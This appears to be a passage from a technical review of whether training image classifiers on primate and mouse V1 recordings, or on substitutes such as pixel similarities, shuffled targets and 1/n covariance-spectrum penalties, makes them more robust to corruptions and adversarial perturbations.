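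If a network trained on the unexplained part were more robust than its shuffled control, mouse V1 would be contributing something that pixel similarity lacks. That might still be something as simple as a few fixed edge filters, which depend only on the image but produce similarities that differ from the pixel ones. If the two networks were equally robust, the recordings would probably add nothing useful beyond the pixels, as far as this training method can reveal. No one appears to have published this test.

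### Low spatial frequencies as a common explanation

In their 2023 follow-up, Li and colleagues suggested that mouse data makes a classifier more robust partly by shifting it towards low spatial frequencies, which would explain why both targets work. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the image and carry its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency patterns carry fine edges and texture. Ordinary classifiers use a lot of fine detail, and adversarial perturbations exploit this.

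Similarities computed from pixels could plausibly replace mouse recordings because mouse vision is coarse. Neurons in mouse V1 respond most strongly to patterns of about 0.04 cycles per degree of visual angle. The photographs in the experiment were about 67.5 degrees high, so a typical neuron responded most strongly to about 0.04 × 67.5 = 2.7 cycles per image. Li and colleagues also found that a few dimensions capture most of the mouse similarity matrix, and that the strongest respond to gradual changes in brightness across the image.

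To find which frequencies a network depends on, they computed the smallest successful perturbation for each of 1,000 images and measured its power at each frequency. The power should be concentrated at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. Half of the power lay below 0.442 cycles per pixel for the ordinary network and below 0.316 for the mouse-trained one. These correspond to about 14 and 10 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide.

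They confirmed the shift with hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another from a different category. As the dividing frequency rises, more of the hybrid comes from the first photograph, and eventually the network switches to that photograph's label. The ordinary network switched at about 8.4 cycles per image and the mouse-trained one at about 5.9, so the mouse-trained network needed less of the low-frequency photograph to recognize it. It also improved most on images corrupted with fine-grained noise.

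Attias and colleagues found the same signs in their pixel-trained networks. Perturbations had to contain more low-frequency power to fool them, and the networks improved most on high-frequency corruptions. Pixel similarity could well produce this effect, because low frequencies account for most of the variance in natural images and so dominate the cosine similarity between two photographs.

The threshold strengthens the effect. If two photographs share a coarse pattern that accounts for 90% of the variance in each, and their fine details are unrelated, their pixel similarity is about 0.9. Under the plain target, the network can match that value and still use a tenth of its variance for the details. The thresholded target is 1, so the network has to ignore the details to match it. This would explain why thresholding improved on plain pixels, but Attias and colleagues do not test this explanation.

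A shared preference for low frequencies is only modest evidence of a shared mechanism, because many robust networks have it. Li and colleagues analyzed seven CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial images and two trained to withstand common corruptions, and all nine relied on lower frequencies than ordinary networks did. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) also reports that the spatial frequencies robust networks prefer are closer to those of macaque V1 than the ones non-robust networks prefer. In these networks, robustness may cause the frequency preference rather than result from it.

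### How much robustness does blurring produce?

To test the cause directly, Li and colleagues put a fixed blurring layer in front of an ordinary ResNet18 and trained it on color CIFAR-10. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies a wave of f cycles per pixel by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

With σ = 1.5, as in their experiment, the blur preserves 64% of the strength of a wave of 0.1 cycles per pixel but only 1.8% at 0.3 cycles per pixel. An attacker using fine detail therefore needs a much larger perturbation to get the same signal through. The attacks could compute gradients through the blurring layer, so hidden gradients do not explain the result.

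Another network received only the 512 strongest principal components of each image, out of 3,072 dimensions. Principal components are the patterns along which the training images vary most, and for natural images the strongest ones are mainly low in frequency. Li and colleagues measured all of the networks below with targeted attacks:

| Network | Average smallest L-infinity perturbation (units of 1/255) |
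|---|---|
| Six ordinary networks, color | 1.03 to 1.75 |
| Blurred input, color | 2.30 |
| 512 principal components, color | 2.69 |
| Seven adversarially trained networks, color | 15.33 to 18.45 |
| Ordinary ResNet18, grayscale | 1.34 |
| Mouse-trained ResNet18, grayscale | 3.09 |

Blurring raised the average perturbation to about 1.7 times the mean of the six ordinary networks, and the principal components raised it to about twice the mean. Mouse data raised it to 2.3 times that of an ordinary network. A fixed filter that needs no neural data therefore achieves a similar, though probably smaller, gain. The comparison is rough because the mouse-trained network used grayscale images and the color networks include no ordinary ResNet18.

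Blurring lowered clean accuracy from around 94.5% to 90.7%. Part of the gain could therefore come from the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that affects many regularizers.

Li and colleagues say the filtered networks are about as robust as those produced by much more elaborate methods. That is reasonable for common corruptions on CIFAR-10, because most of the networks they compared, apart from those trained specifically for corruptions, fell close to the curve they obtained by varying the amount of blur. But it overstates robustness to adversarial attacks, where the blurred network achieved only about 6% of the gain from adversarial training.

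Reliance on low frequencies also does not seem to fully explain robustness. The blurred networks switched labels on hybrid images at about 3.9 cycles per image, well below the mouse-trained network's 5.9, so they relied more on low frequencies, but their robustness improved by a smaller factor. Too much blur also made networks worse on corrupted images because it removed details they needed for recognition.

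A similar mismatch appears in the network that Li and colleagues tested after training on monkey V1 data. Its average smallest perturbation rose from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255, but the half-power frequency fell only from 0.316 to 0.306 cycles per pixel. They suspect that monkey V1 encodes other robust features, and claim only that low frequencies explain part of the benefit.

A fairer test would use grayscale CIFAR-10 and choose the amount of blur so that the blurred and mouse-trained networks switch labels at the same frequency. If the mouse-trained network still needed larger perturbations at the same clean accuracy, mouse V1 would be contributing something besides a preference for coarse patterns. Adding a thresholded-pixel network would show whether pixels can provide that additional contribution too.

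### Steering networks towards particular frequencies

Shao and colleagues ran the most thorough recent test of the frequency explanation, although their networks learned from human fMRI, not mouse recordings. Across their brain-trained and control networks, robustness rose with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.87), and even more consistently with reliance on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image (0.98). Earlier work had identified this band, which they call the human channel, as critical for human object recognition.

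They then trained new networks without brain data to rely more on each band. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phase of every wave outside the chosen band. Phase determines where the light and dark parts of a wave fall, so scrambling destroys the shapes in those frequencies but leaves their power unchanged. In these images, only the chosen band still contained useful information about the object.

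Steering networks towards the human channel did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it, despite the correlation of 0.98. Steering them towards low frequencies improved it modestly, even though this changed which frequencies they relied on far more than brain data had. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations and not the main reason for the robustness.

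Their result does not transfer directly to mouse V1. They guided a late layer of an ImageNet classifier, whereas the mouse target acts on early layers of a network for much smaller images. Phase scrambling also differs from blurring because it leaves high-frequency power in the images as a kind of noise. But the pattern agrees with the CIFAR-10 figures, in which a strong push towards low frequencies gave less robustness than its size would suggest.

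Other researchers are looking for regularizers based on what is already known about vision. In *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Bansal and Kancharla use a computational model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the cortex, to shape a classifier's input gradients. Their method also contains a separate term that encourages stability under noise, so a gain from the full method would not by itself show that the model of the visual system helped.

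## Do shuffled or random targets match recordings from monkey V1?

Networks trained with shuffled or random targets are almost as accurate on undamaged images as networks trained with recordings from monkey V1. On noisy, blurred or otherwise damaged images, a shuffled target gave no benefit. The evidence comes from three studies with different brain losses. Federer and colleagues matched similarity matrices, Pirlot and colleagues maximized correlations with deep canonical correlation analysis (deep CCA), and Safarani and colleagues predicted the recorded responses.

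| Brain loss | Year | Images with a neural target | Outcome | Ordinary network | Real V1 data | Shuffled V1 data | Reproduced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity matching | 2020 | 270 | Clean accuracy (%) | 46.5 | 49.7 | Slightly below real data | Close to 100% |
| Deep CCA | 2022 | 956 | Clean accuracy (%) | 47.4 | 52.3 | About 51.9 | About 92% |
| Response prediction | 2021 | 100,000 | Robustness score | 100 | 118 | 98 | −11% |

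### Similarity matching and a better optimizer

Federer and colleagues trained CORnet-Z, a small network with four convolutional blocks named after the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT, to classify CIFAR-100 photographs into 100 categories. The target for the brain loss was a similarity matrix for 270 natural images, computed directly from the recordings without a predictive model and averaged over ten sessions with 392 neurons in total. They applied this loss to the V1 block during only the first 10 of 100 passes through the training set. Applying it throughout training gave a similar gain.

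Accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points. The same target lowered accuracy slightly when applied to the V4 block and much more when applied to the IT block, so adding this kind of loss does not always help.

In the main comparison, the network trained on shuffled V1 data was nearly as accurate as the one trained on real data. Networks trained on either kind of random numbers did worse than the one trained on real data. Federer and colleagues show these accuracies only in a chart, but they give figures for a related measure based on CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses, which are groups of categories such as small mammals. Labeling a hamster as a mouse is a milder error than labeling it as something outside that superclass.

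| Target | Errors within the correct superclass (%) | Reproduced share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 0% |
| Real V1 similarities | 23.9 | 100% |
| Shuffled V1 responses | 23.9 | 100% |
| Noise-matched numbers | 23.7 | 82% |
| Random numbers with a mean of 5 | 22.6 | −18% |

The whole effect is 1.1 points, so the three controls' shares of it have standard errors of roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. Errors this large make the noise-matched numbers indistinguishable from real recordings, but both are still distinguishable from the numbers with a mean of 5.

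Federer and colleagues conclude that the network probably learns from the target how V1 activity is distributed, and that it doesn't need the responses to particular images to do so. The controls support the claim about particular images better than the claim about the distribution. Nearly every target similarity is about 0.42 with the noise-matched numbers and about 0.99 with the numbers that have a mean of 5, so the comparison mainly shows that 0.99 is the worse target.

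The size of the gain also depends on how well the ordinary network was trained. Federer and colleagues repeated the experiment with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam alone raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 46.5% to 49.2%. If we treat the change of optimizer as a control, its reproduced share is

(49.17 − 46.48) / (49.69 − 46.48) = 0.84

With Adam, V1 data raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, to 50.1%, so most of the original gain did not require a second loss.

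Federer and colleagues tested robustness only to wrong labels in the training set, not to noisy images or adversarial perturbations. Networks trained on V1 data did better than the ordinary network when 10% to 50% of the labels were wrong. At 10%, networks trained on random matrices with matching statistics also did better than the ordinary network.

### Four targets for the same correlation loss

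Pirlot and colleagues kept the network, the classification task and the source of the recordings, but replaced similarity matching with deep CCA. They averaged each response over 20 repeats and reduced each of the ten sessions to 80 principal components, giving 800 numbers per image. Federer and colleagues count only about 39 neurons per session, too few to yield 80 components, so the two groups must have selected units from the recordings differently.

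In the thesis version of the work, Pirlot and colleagues report the best accuracy for each of four targets, all at a regularization weight of 0.75. For superclass accuracy, an answer is correct if it falls in the right superclass.

| Target | Accuracy (%) | Reproduced share | Superclass accuracy (%) | Reproduced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.38 | 0% | 59 | 0% |
| Real V1 data | 52.61 | 100% | 64.61 | 100% |
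| Shuffled V1 data | 52.34 | 95% | 63.50 | 80% |
| Noise-matched numbers | 52.31 | 94% | 64.19 | 93% |
| Standard normal noise | 52.26 | 93% | 64.11 | 91% |

The preprint's figures differ slightly. It reports 52.3% for real data at a weight of 0.5, with shuffled data within 0.4 points of that. Under both sets of figures, training on a target with no information about the images produces over 90% of the accuracy gain from real data.

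Pirlot and colleagues point out that accuracy falls in order from the most brain-like target to the least. This order is probably due to chance, because shuffled data and standard normal noise differ by 0.08 points, or eight of the 10,000 test images, and the shuffled data come last on superclass accuracy.

Standard normal noise succeeded with deep CCA, whereas Federer and colleagues found that random numbers worked better when they matched the statistics of V1. The difference between the two losses explains the different results. Deep CCA uses correlation, which stays the same when we add a constant to one side or multiply it by a positive number. Noise-matched numbers are just standard normal numbers multiplied by the standard deviation of the recordings and shifted by their mean, so for deep CCA the two targets are practically the same control. Their accuracies differ by only 0.05 points.

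### Could memorizing 956 images explain the gain?

Nothing the network learns about random numbers can carry over to new images, so the benefit of training on them must be a side effect. For example, the network might memorize which numbers belong to each of the 956 images, and its filters might improve in the process.

A count of dimensions shows how easily deep CCA can fit arbitrary numbers. After subtracting averages, 956 images leave 955 independent directions in which a set of values can vary. The brain data span up to 800 of them. If the network's layer has 165 independent features, these span another 165, and the two sets must overlap in at least

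800 + 165 − 955 = 10

dimensions. Each shared dimension gives a pair of weighted sums with a correlation of exactly 1, and the loss uses ten pairs. A perfect score on the training images is therefore possible whatever the 800 numbers are. If the recordings contained only 392 independent numbers per image, the layer would need 573 features, which is still undemanding for a convolutional layer that outputs one number per filter at every position. The small networks on each side, with three layers of 1,024 units, make the fit easier still.

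If training came close to this perfect score, all four networks were solving nearly the same problem, and we would expect similar accuracies. To assign each image its own code, a network also needs features that tell the images apart, and these might help with classification. But the small networks could do most of the matching with features an ordinary classifier already has, and then the shared filters would barely change. Memorization is a plausible cause of the gain, but the accuracy figures do not establish it. Drawing new random numbers for every pass through the images would make memorization impossible, so any remaining gain would have to come from something else.

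A lower effective learning rate is another possible explanation. The total loss gives the classification loss a weight of 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.75 the classification gradient is a quarter of its usual size. The layers after the V1 block learn from that gradient alone. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, they train as they would in an ordinary network with a learning rate of 0.0025. Smaller steps often slow training but improve the final result, whatever targets the second loss uses.

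Part of the training record fits this explanation. The ordinary network stopped improving after about 40 epochs, while the regularized ones gained roughly another 5%. At high weights, the regularized networks started behind the ordinary one and overtook it later. Pirlot and colleagues also tried ResNet-50, a much larger network, with a schedule that lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0008. In that test, real V1 data raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 68.6%, and weights of 0.25 or more reduced it.

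However, Pirlot and colleagues also describe networks with weights of 0.5 or more as ahead of the ordinary one very early in training, which smaller steps would not explain. If they used Adam, the smaller-steps argument would mostly fail, because Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the loss. Training an ordinary network at a learning rate of 0.0025 would settle the question and would take little compute.

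### Real recordings under a single-step attack

The same networks differed more under attack. Pirlot and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that can overstate robustness. At low to moderate attack strengths, the network trained on real V1 data classified more images correctly than the one trained on shuffled data. Their clean accuracies were within 0.4 points of each other, so that difference cannot explain much of the advantage.

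The main comparison uses a regularization weight of 0.5 for real data and 0.75 for shuffled data, the weights with the best accuracy in the preprint. According to the thesis version by Pirlot and colleagues, a weight of 0.75 gives more robustness to weak attacks and a weight of 0.5 gives more robustness to strong ones, for both real and artificial targets. The shuffled network therefore had the better weight for weak attacks and still did worse than the network trained with real data, which strengthens the case for real data. Its weight was less suited to strong attacks, which may partly explain why it did worse than the ordinary network at attack strengths above 0.75.

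In a supplementary comparison, all four targets had a weight of 0.75. Real data did best at low attack strengths, but standard normal noise did better at higher ones. The preprint puts the crossover at about 2.5 and the thesis at about 0.4. The 2.5 is probably a misprint, because the preprint also reports that the regularized networks outperform the ordinary one only up to a strength of 0.5. Both noise targets also beat shuffled data as the attacks grew stronger.

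The results at high attack strengths are weak evidence about ordinary adversarial robustness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a strength of 0.4 changes every pixel by 102 of the 255 steps between black and white, about 25 times the 4/255 budget common in tests on ImageNet. Results at the low end of the range are more relevant, and networks trained on the real recordings performed best there. The preprint plots the results as curves without giving the numbers, so we cannot calculate what share of the benefit the shuffled or random targets reproduced. We also cannot tell whether the advantage of the real recordings would hold under an attack with many steps.

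### Testing on 14 common corruptions

Safarani and colleagues trained VGG-19, a deeper convolutional network, to sort small grayscale photographs into 200 categories. They damaged the test images in 14 ways, each at five levels of severity. For each type of damage, they divided a network's accuracy by the ordinary network's, then averaged the 14 ratios, so a network that does as well as the ordinary one scores 100%.

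This score weights all types of damage equally, including those under which every network performs badly. An improvement from 2% to 3% accuracy under one type counts as much as one from 20% to 30% under another. A high score may therefore partly reflect gains that would hardly matter in practice.

Training on predicted V1 responses gave a score of 118%, compared with 100% for the ordinary network. Training on the recorded responses gave 109%, and training on shuffled predicted responses gave 98%. The shuffled control therefore reproduced (98 − 100) / (118 − 100), or −11%, of the gain from predicted responses. The network trained on predicted responses beat the ordinary one on 9 of the 14 types of image corruption, mostly noise, blur and digital damage. It did best on pixelation and worst on reduced contrast, and it gained nothing on weather effects such as fog and snow.

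The shuffled network does somewhat better after adjusting for clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 91% of the ordinary network's, but its score on damaged images was 98%, so damage hurt it proportionally less. Dividing each score by relative clean accuracy gives 108% for the shuffled network and 126% for the V1-trained one, so the shuffled network reproduces 8/26, or about 0.3, of the V1-trained network's gain. The correction is rough because the scores come from three training runs per network and the clean accuracies from five. The V1-trained network scores well above the shuffled one with or without the correction.

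Safarani and colleagues also trained 60 networks with 12 ratios of neural to classification batches, from 1:15 to 5:1. After controlling for accuracy on clean images, they found that networks that predicted V1 better were more robust. The slope was 54.72, which seems to mean that explaining another tenth of the variance in V1 responses went with 5.5 more points of robustness. For networks trained on shuffled targets, the slope was 0.26.

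The two slopes differ by a factor of about 200, but they are not really comparable. If there were also 60 shuffled networks, the reported p-value of 0.034 implies a standard error of about 0.12 for their slope. If their robustness scores scattered by 3 points around the fitted line, their explained variance would need a standard deviation of at least 3 to give a standard error that small. Explained variance cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so many of these networks probably predicted V1 far worse than a constant would. One more unit of explained variance means something quite different when predictions are that bad.

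The correlation between V1 prediction and robustness among V1-trained networks also has a simpler weakness. Using a larger share of neural batches both improves V1 prediction and strengthens the regularization, and either could have raised robustness.

### A robust artificial teacher

The shuffled control's failure does not by itself show how much robustness a good target could have given, so Safarani and colleagues estimated this with a positive control, MTL-Oracle ("MTL" stands for multi-task learning). It learned to predict artificial V1 responses generated by the Oracle, a classifier trained on damaged images.

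Co-training changes only the early layers of a network, so the researchers restricted the Oracle in the same way. After its first round of training, they kept its early layers fixed, reset all the later ones, and retrained those on clean images alone. Any remaining robustness had to come from the early layers.

MTL-Oracle came close to the Oracle on most types of damage, although it had trained only on clean images. Its clean accuracy was 49.6%, about the same as the ordinary network's 49.3%. The method can therefore transfer robustness through responses to undamaged images, as the neural co-training hypothesis requires, without reducing clean accuracy. Training on V1 predictions, however, reduced it by 3 points.

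The Oracle had trained on the same 14 types of damage used in the test, so MTL-Oracle's win does not make the artificial teacher a better model of vision. The monkeys viewed only clean images, and nobody chose their V1 features for this test. A fairer comparison would test both co-trained networks on types of damage the Oracle had never seen. If MTL-Oracle still won, an artificial teacher would be the cheaper source of robustness. If the V1-trained network won, the recordings would be providing more general robustness than training on a fixed list of damage types does.

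### Learned loss weights favor learnable targets

The automatic balancing that Safarani and colleagues used also affects the comparison between real and shuffled targets. Their full loss is:

L = CE / σ_c² + MSE / (2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n

CE is the classification cross-entropy, and MSE is the mean squared error of the predicted neural responses. Training adjusts σ_c and σ_n along with the network's filters. The logarithms keep both values from growing very large, which would shrink the loss without improving CE or MSE.

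To find the best σ_n for a given error, we set the derivative of L with respect to σ_n to zero:

−MSE / σ_n³ + 1 / σ_n = 0, so σ_n² = MSE

The learned noise variance settles at the error itself, and the weight on the neural loss becomes 1 / (2 × MSE).

Suppose the neural targets have a variance of 1 and the network starts by predicting a constant, so the error is 1 and the weight is 0.5. If training on the real targets reduces the error to 0.1, their weight rises to 5. With shuffled targets, the error stays at 1 and the weight at 0.5 unless the network memorizes them. The tenfold difference is only an illustration, because Safarani and colleagues do not report the final errors, but the formula gives the real targets more weight whenever the network predicts them better than the shuffled ones.

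Substituting σ_n² = MSE into the loss gives ½ log MSE plus a constant, so halving the error lowers the loss by the same amount whether the error falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.2 to 0.1. The neural loss therefore keeps changing the filters even when predictions of the real targets are already good, but shuffled targets allow no such improvement in prediction.

The comparison between 118% and 98% therefore mixes two differences, because the V1-trained network's target contained information about each image and its regularization was probably also much stronger. To separate them, an experimenter would train both networks at several fixed weights, including the shuffled network at the weight reached with the real data.

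However, the low weight alone seems unlikely to explain the control's failure. Shuffled responses did affect the network, reducing clean accuracy by 4.6 points, about six standard errors. Learning the balance did not cause this loss, because MTL-Oracle used the same formula and lost no accuracy. A higher weight would probably reduce clean accuracy further, which tends to lower the robustness score as well. Some weight might give a better result than 98%, but it would be surprising if it closed a gap of 20 points.

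The formula may also have weakened the effect of the recorded responses by limiting their weight. Suppose that four fifths of their variance is noise that differs between presentations. No network can predict that part, so the error cannot fall below 0.8 and the weight cannot rise above about 0.6, compared with 5 in the example of well-predicted targets. If Safarani and colleagues used the same squared-error loss here, weaker regularization could explain some of the gap between 109% and 118%. Training with a fixed weight would show how much of the noise problem comes from the automatic balancing.

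### Evidence against a pure low-pass filter

A network can resist fine-grained noise simply by ignoring high spatial frequencies, which seems to be part of the effect of training on mouse data. Safarani and colleagues checked for this by reconstructing images from the layer that had learned to predict V1. They started with a noisy photograph and searched for another image that produced nearly the same activity in that layer, with a limit on the image's total contrast. This limit concentrates the contrast where the layer is most sensitive.

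Near the original image, the reconstruction keeps a fraction

h / (h + γ)

of each pattern in the photograph, where h is the layer's sensitivity to the pattern and γ depends on the contrast limit. With γ = 1, a pattern with a sensitivity of 9 keeps 90% of its strength, and one with a sensitivity of 0.25 keeps 20%.

The V1-trained network's reconstructions had less background noise and stronger edges and object boundaries than the ordinary network's. To test whether frequency filtering could account for this, Safarani and colleagues built a spectral control. They adjusted the original noisy photograph to match the reconstruction's strength at each frequency, but kept the photograph's arrangement of light and dark. The two images should look alike if the network only filtered frequencies, but the spectral control had more background noise and weaker edges.

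This comparison of example images is reasonable evidence that low-pass filtering does not explain all of the robustness, but it does not measure how much filtering contributes. Similarly, the 2023 follow-up to the mouse study found that a network trained on monkey recordings became more robust with almost no change in the frequencies it relied on.

To describe the change more specifically, Safarani and colleagues then used DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people look, to mark the regions most likely to attract attention in 70 undamaged photographs. When contrast was limited, the V1-trained network's reconstructions had more of it in those regions than the ordinary network's or the Oracle's, and in most cases more than the spectral control's. This fits a theory that V1 helps direct attention to conspicuous parts of a scene.

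However, the measurement doesn't include the shuffled network, so it cannot show that the effect depends on what the neurons encode about each image. Safarani and colleagues also used one optimizer to reconstruct images from the co-trained networks and another for the ordinary network and the Oracle, which could explain some of the visible differences between the reconstructions. The spectral control avoids this problem because its frequencies come from the same reconstruction it is compared with.

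### Why the three studies can all be right

Random targets can improve either clean accuracy or robustness without improving the other. CORnet-Z is a small network that reached only about 47% on CIFAR-100, and changing the optimizer alone improved its accuracy by nearly 3 points, so almost any sensible change to its training might help. Safarani and colleagues trained VGG-19 with random crops, flips and rotations, and a penalty on large filter weights. Another regularizer was therefore less likely to help, and neither real nor shuffled V1 data improved the network's clean accuracy.

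Pirlot and colleagues provide the best evidence that the answer depends on which outcome is measured. Shuffled data recovered over 90% of the accuracy gain, but real data did better against weak attacks. Both outcomes were measured on the same networks, so differences between laboratories, recordings or architectures cannot explain the contrast.

The form of the loss also matters. A shuffled target has little effect when a readout can predict a constant, and the learned weighting weakens that effect further. The design of the controls may therefore explain some of the difference between the reproduced shares of 92% and −11%.

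Exchanging the tests would show how much the choice of test affects the results. Researchers could test Pirlot and colleagues' four kinds of network on the 14 common corruptions, and Safarani and colleagues' networks with an iterative white-box attack. Neither test needs new recordings. Safarani and colleagues have published their data and code, and Federer and colleagues have published their trained networks, so researchers could run both tests on the latter without retraining.

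## Is the statistical structure of V1 activity enough without recordings of each image?

Federer and colleagues suggested that a network trained on V1 data may learn only how V1 activity is distributed. Their noise targets matched only the mean and spread of that activity. A more specific test uses the covariance spectrum of V1, which describes how the neurons vary together, without recorded responses to individual images. In 2020 a penalty based on this spectrum made small networks harder to fool. Later experiments found that other spectra often work better than the brain's, so the 2020 result is weak evidence that the benefit depends on V1's statistics.

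### The covariance spectrum of mouse V1

Suppose the responses of two neurons each have a variance of 1 across a set of images, and a covariance of 0.8. The sum of their responses, divided by √2, has a variance of 1.8, and the difference, also divided by √2, has a variance of 0.2. These two variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and they make up its spectrum. With no covariance, both eigenvalues would be 1 and the spectrum would be flat, meaning that activity varies equally along every dimension. In a steep spectrum, most of the variance is in a few dimensions.

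Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, measured the spectrum for about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 while showing each mouse about 2,800 natural images twice. The variance of the nth component fell roughly as 1/n, so the 100th component had about one-tenth the variance of the 10th. Natural images also follow a power law, but the 1/n pattern persisted after the researchers removed that power law from the images.

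The exact shape of the variance spectrum is now in dispute. Stringer and colleagues found the principal components from the responses to one repeat of the images, then measured how much the two repeats varied together along them. This removes noise from the measured variance but not from the directions of the components. If noise tilts the first direction by 30 degrees towards the second, and the true variances are 1 and 0.5, the estimate for the first is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.88.

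*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) avoided the older method's bias by making unbiased estimates of averages of powers of the eigenvalues, then finding the spectrum that fits them. In all seven recordings, the variance of the nth component fell as about 1/n^0.5 over the first ten components and as about 1/n^1.2 after that. On this estimate, 357 dimensions capture 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under a 1/n law. The 2025 journal version also finds a broken power law. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* describes the same bias in the older method.

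### Why slow decay could make a network fragile

Stringer and colleagues proved that, for a very large population, the responses can change smoothly with the image only if the variance falls faster than 1/n^α, where

α = 1 + 2/d

and d is the number of dimensions along which the images vary. The case d = 1 shows where the bound comes from. Let the stimulus be an angle, and let component n be a wave that goes through n cycles as the angle turns once. A wave with n cycles changes n times as fast as a wave with one, so it adds n² times its variance to the squared sensitivity of the population, which measures how far the responses move when the angle changes slightly. The table compares two rates of decay, with the variance of the first component set to 1.

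| Variance of component n | Total variance, 10 components | Total variance, 1,000 components | Squared sensitivity, 10 components | Squared sensitivity, 1,000 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² (slow) | 1.55 | 1.64 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1/n⁴ (fast) | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.55 | 1.64 |

Under slow decay, the last 990 components add only 6% to the variance but multiply the squared sensitivity by 100. For d = 1, the formula gives a boundary of 1/n³. With more dimensions, many waves share each frequency, so frequency rises more slowly with n and the bound on the exponent falls, to 1.2 for d = 10 and 1.02 for d = 100. An exponent near 1 is therefore about the slowest decay that still allows smooth responses to natural images.

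The bound is necessary for smoothness but not sufficient, because the spectrum does not determine which image differences each component encodes. Swapping the variances of the first and thousandth waves in the fast example leaves the spectrum unchanged but raises the squared sensitivity from 1.64 to about a million. A network can therefore have V1's spectrum and still respond mostly to fine detail.

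### A 1/n penalty on handwritten digits

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, tested whether the spectrum causes robustness by imposing it on artificial networks. One of them, Kenneth Harris, had also worked on the mouse study. For a layer with N neurons and eigenvalues λₙ, they added the penalty

(β/N) × Σ [(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1)]

where γₙ is proportional to 1/n and β is the regularization weight. The sum starts at the tenth component, where the target equals the network's own eigenvalue, so the penalty constrains the shape of the tail but not the total variance. The extra term punishes slow decay. A component with 1.5 times its target variance costs 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and one with half its target costs only 0.25.

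This target is strictly synthetic. Only the power law's exponent and starting point come from the brain, and the network can match both whatever features it learns. A target made from pixel similarities also needs no recordings, but it specifies which images the network should represent similarly.

Nassar and colleagues trained three kinds of network on MNIST:

- A network with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons
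- A network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each
- A convolutional network with two convolutional layers and a layer of 1,000 neurons

They attacked each one with the single-step fast gradient sign method and with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, both under an L-infinity limit on the perturbation. They tried β at 1, 2 and 5, used three seeds, and plotted accuracy under attack as curves without giving the numerical values.

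The penalty made the one-layer network clearly more robust to both attacks. Penalizing the last hidden layer alone had no effect on the three-layer network, which became more robust only when all three layers were penalized. In the convolutional network, penalizing the last layer alone improved robustness, and penalizing the others as well added little.

Another experiment whitened the middle layer of the three-layer network, which flattens its spectrum. The network became easier to fool, and restoring a 1/n tail in the last layer did not help. The spectrum of the final representation is therefore not enough to make the network robust, since an attacker can exploit any earlier layer.

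A penalty on the input gradient improved adversarial robustness more than the spectral penalty did. Tuning does not explain this result, because the gradient penalty's weight was fixed at 0.01, while the main comparison used the best of three weights for the spectral penalty. The spectral penalty did better on white noise in the convolutional network. The gradient-penalized networks did not have 1/n spectra, so a network can become robust without one.

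The direction of the change also fits poorly with the smoothness argument, which predicts a benefit from removing variance from the later components. Nassar and colleagues report that the penalized one-layer network had a much higher effective dimension than the ordinary one, so the penalty seems to have added variance to those components. Some other effect of the penalty may have produced the robustness.

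### Does the exponent have to be 1?

Nassar and colleagues set the exponent to 1 in every experiment, so their results cannot separate the effect of the brain's spectrum from that of spectral regularization in general. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022) varied the exponent in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, which provided the missing control. They fitted a line to the log eigenvalues against log n and penalized the absolute difference between its slope and a chosen target. Their networks closely followed the earlier designs, and they used the same two attacks and added CIFAR-10.

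| Network | Images | Exponent for best clean accuracy | Exponent for best robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | MNIST | About 3 | Robustness rose with the exponent |
| Three hidden layers | MNIST | About 2.4 | About 2 |
| Convolutional | MNIST | No clear peak, lower values generally better | No clear peak |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Below 1 | About 3 |

An exponent of 1 was not clearly the best for robustness in any of the four cases. On CIFAR-10, the exponents that improved clean accuracy differed from those that improved robustness to attacks, which suggests the usual trade-off between the two. The CIFAR-10 case, a convolutional network trained on photographs, is also the closest of the four to the classifiers in the co-training experiments.

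The corrected mouse spectrum still does not support the idea. Its tail exponent of 1.2 is closer to 2 or 3 than the 2020 target of 1 was, but still well below them. The correction does show that the 2020 target matched the mouse data poorly. From the tenth component to the thousandth, variance falls by a factor of 100 under the target's 1/n law and by about 250 with an exponent of 1.2.

Gerum and colleagues found that lower-dimensional representations were more robust. This also seems to contradict the 2020 result on the simplest network, which became higher-dimensional when Nassar and colleagues made it more robust. The two groups used different penalties, activation functions and measures of dimension, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. Training the same network separately with each penalty, and reporting the full spectrum each time, would probably resolve it.

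Gerum and colleagues cite work by Ghosh and colleagues in which the most accurate networks, trained without a spectral penalty, had exponents near 1. They point out that learning a task well may bring a network's exponent to 1 even if forcing it there does not help. They also speculate that a brain needs more dimensions than a classifier because it performs more than one task. That is plausible, but if so, V1's spectrum would be a poor guide to building a robust classifier.

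No test of the penalty on full-sized photographs seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026.

### Do robust networks acquire the spectrum of V1?

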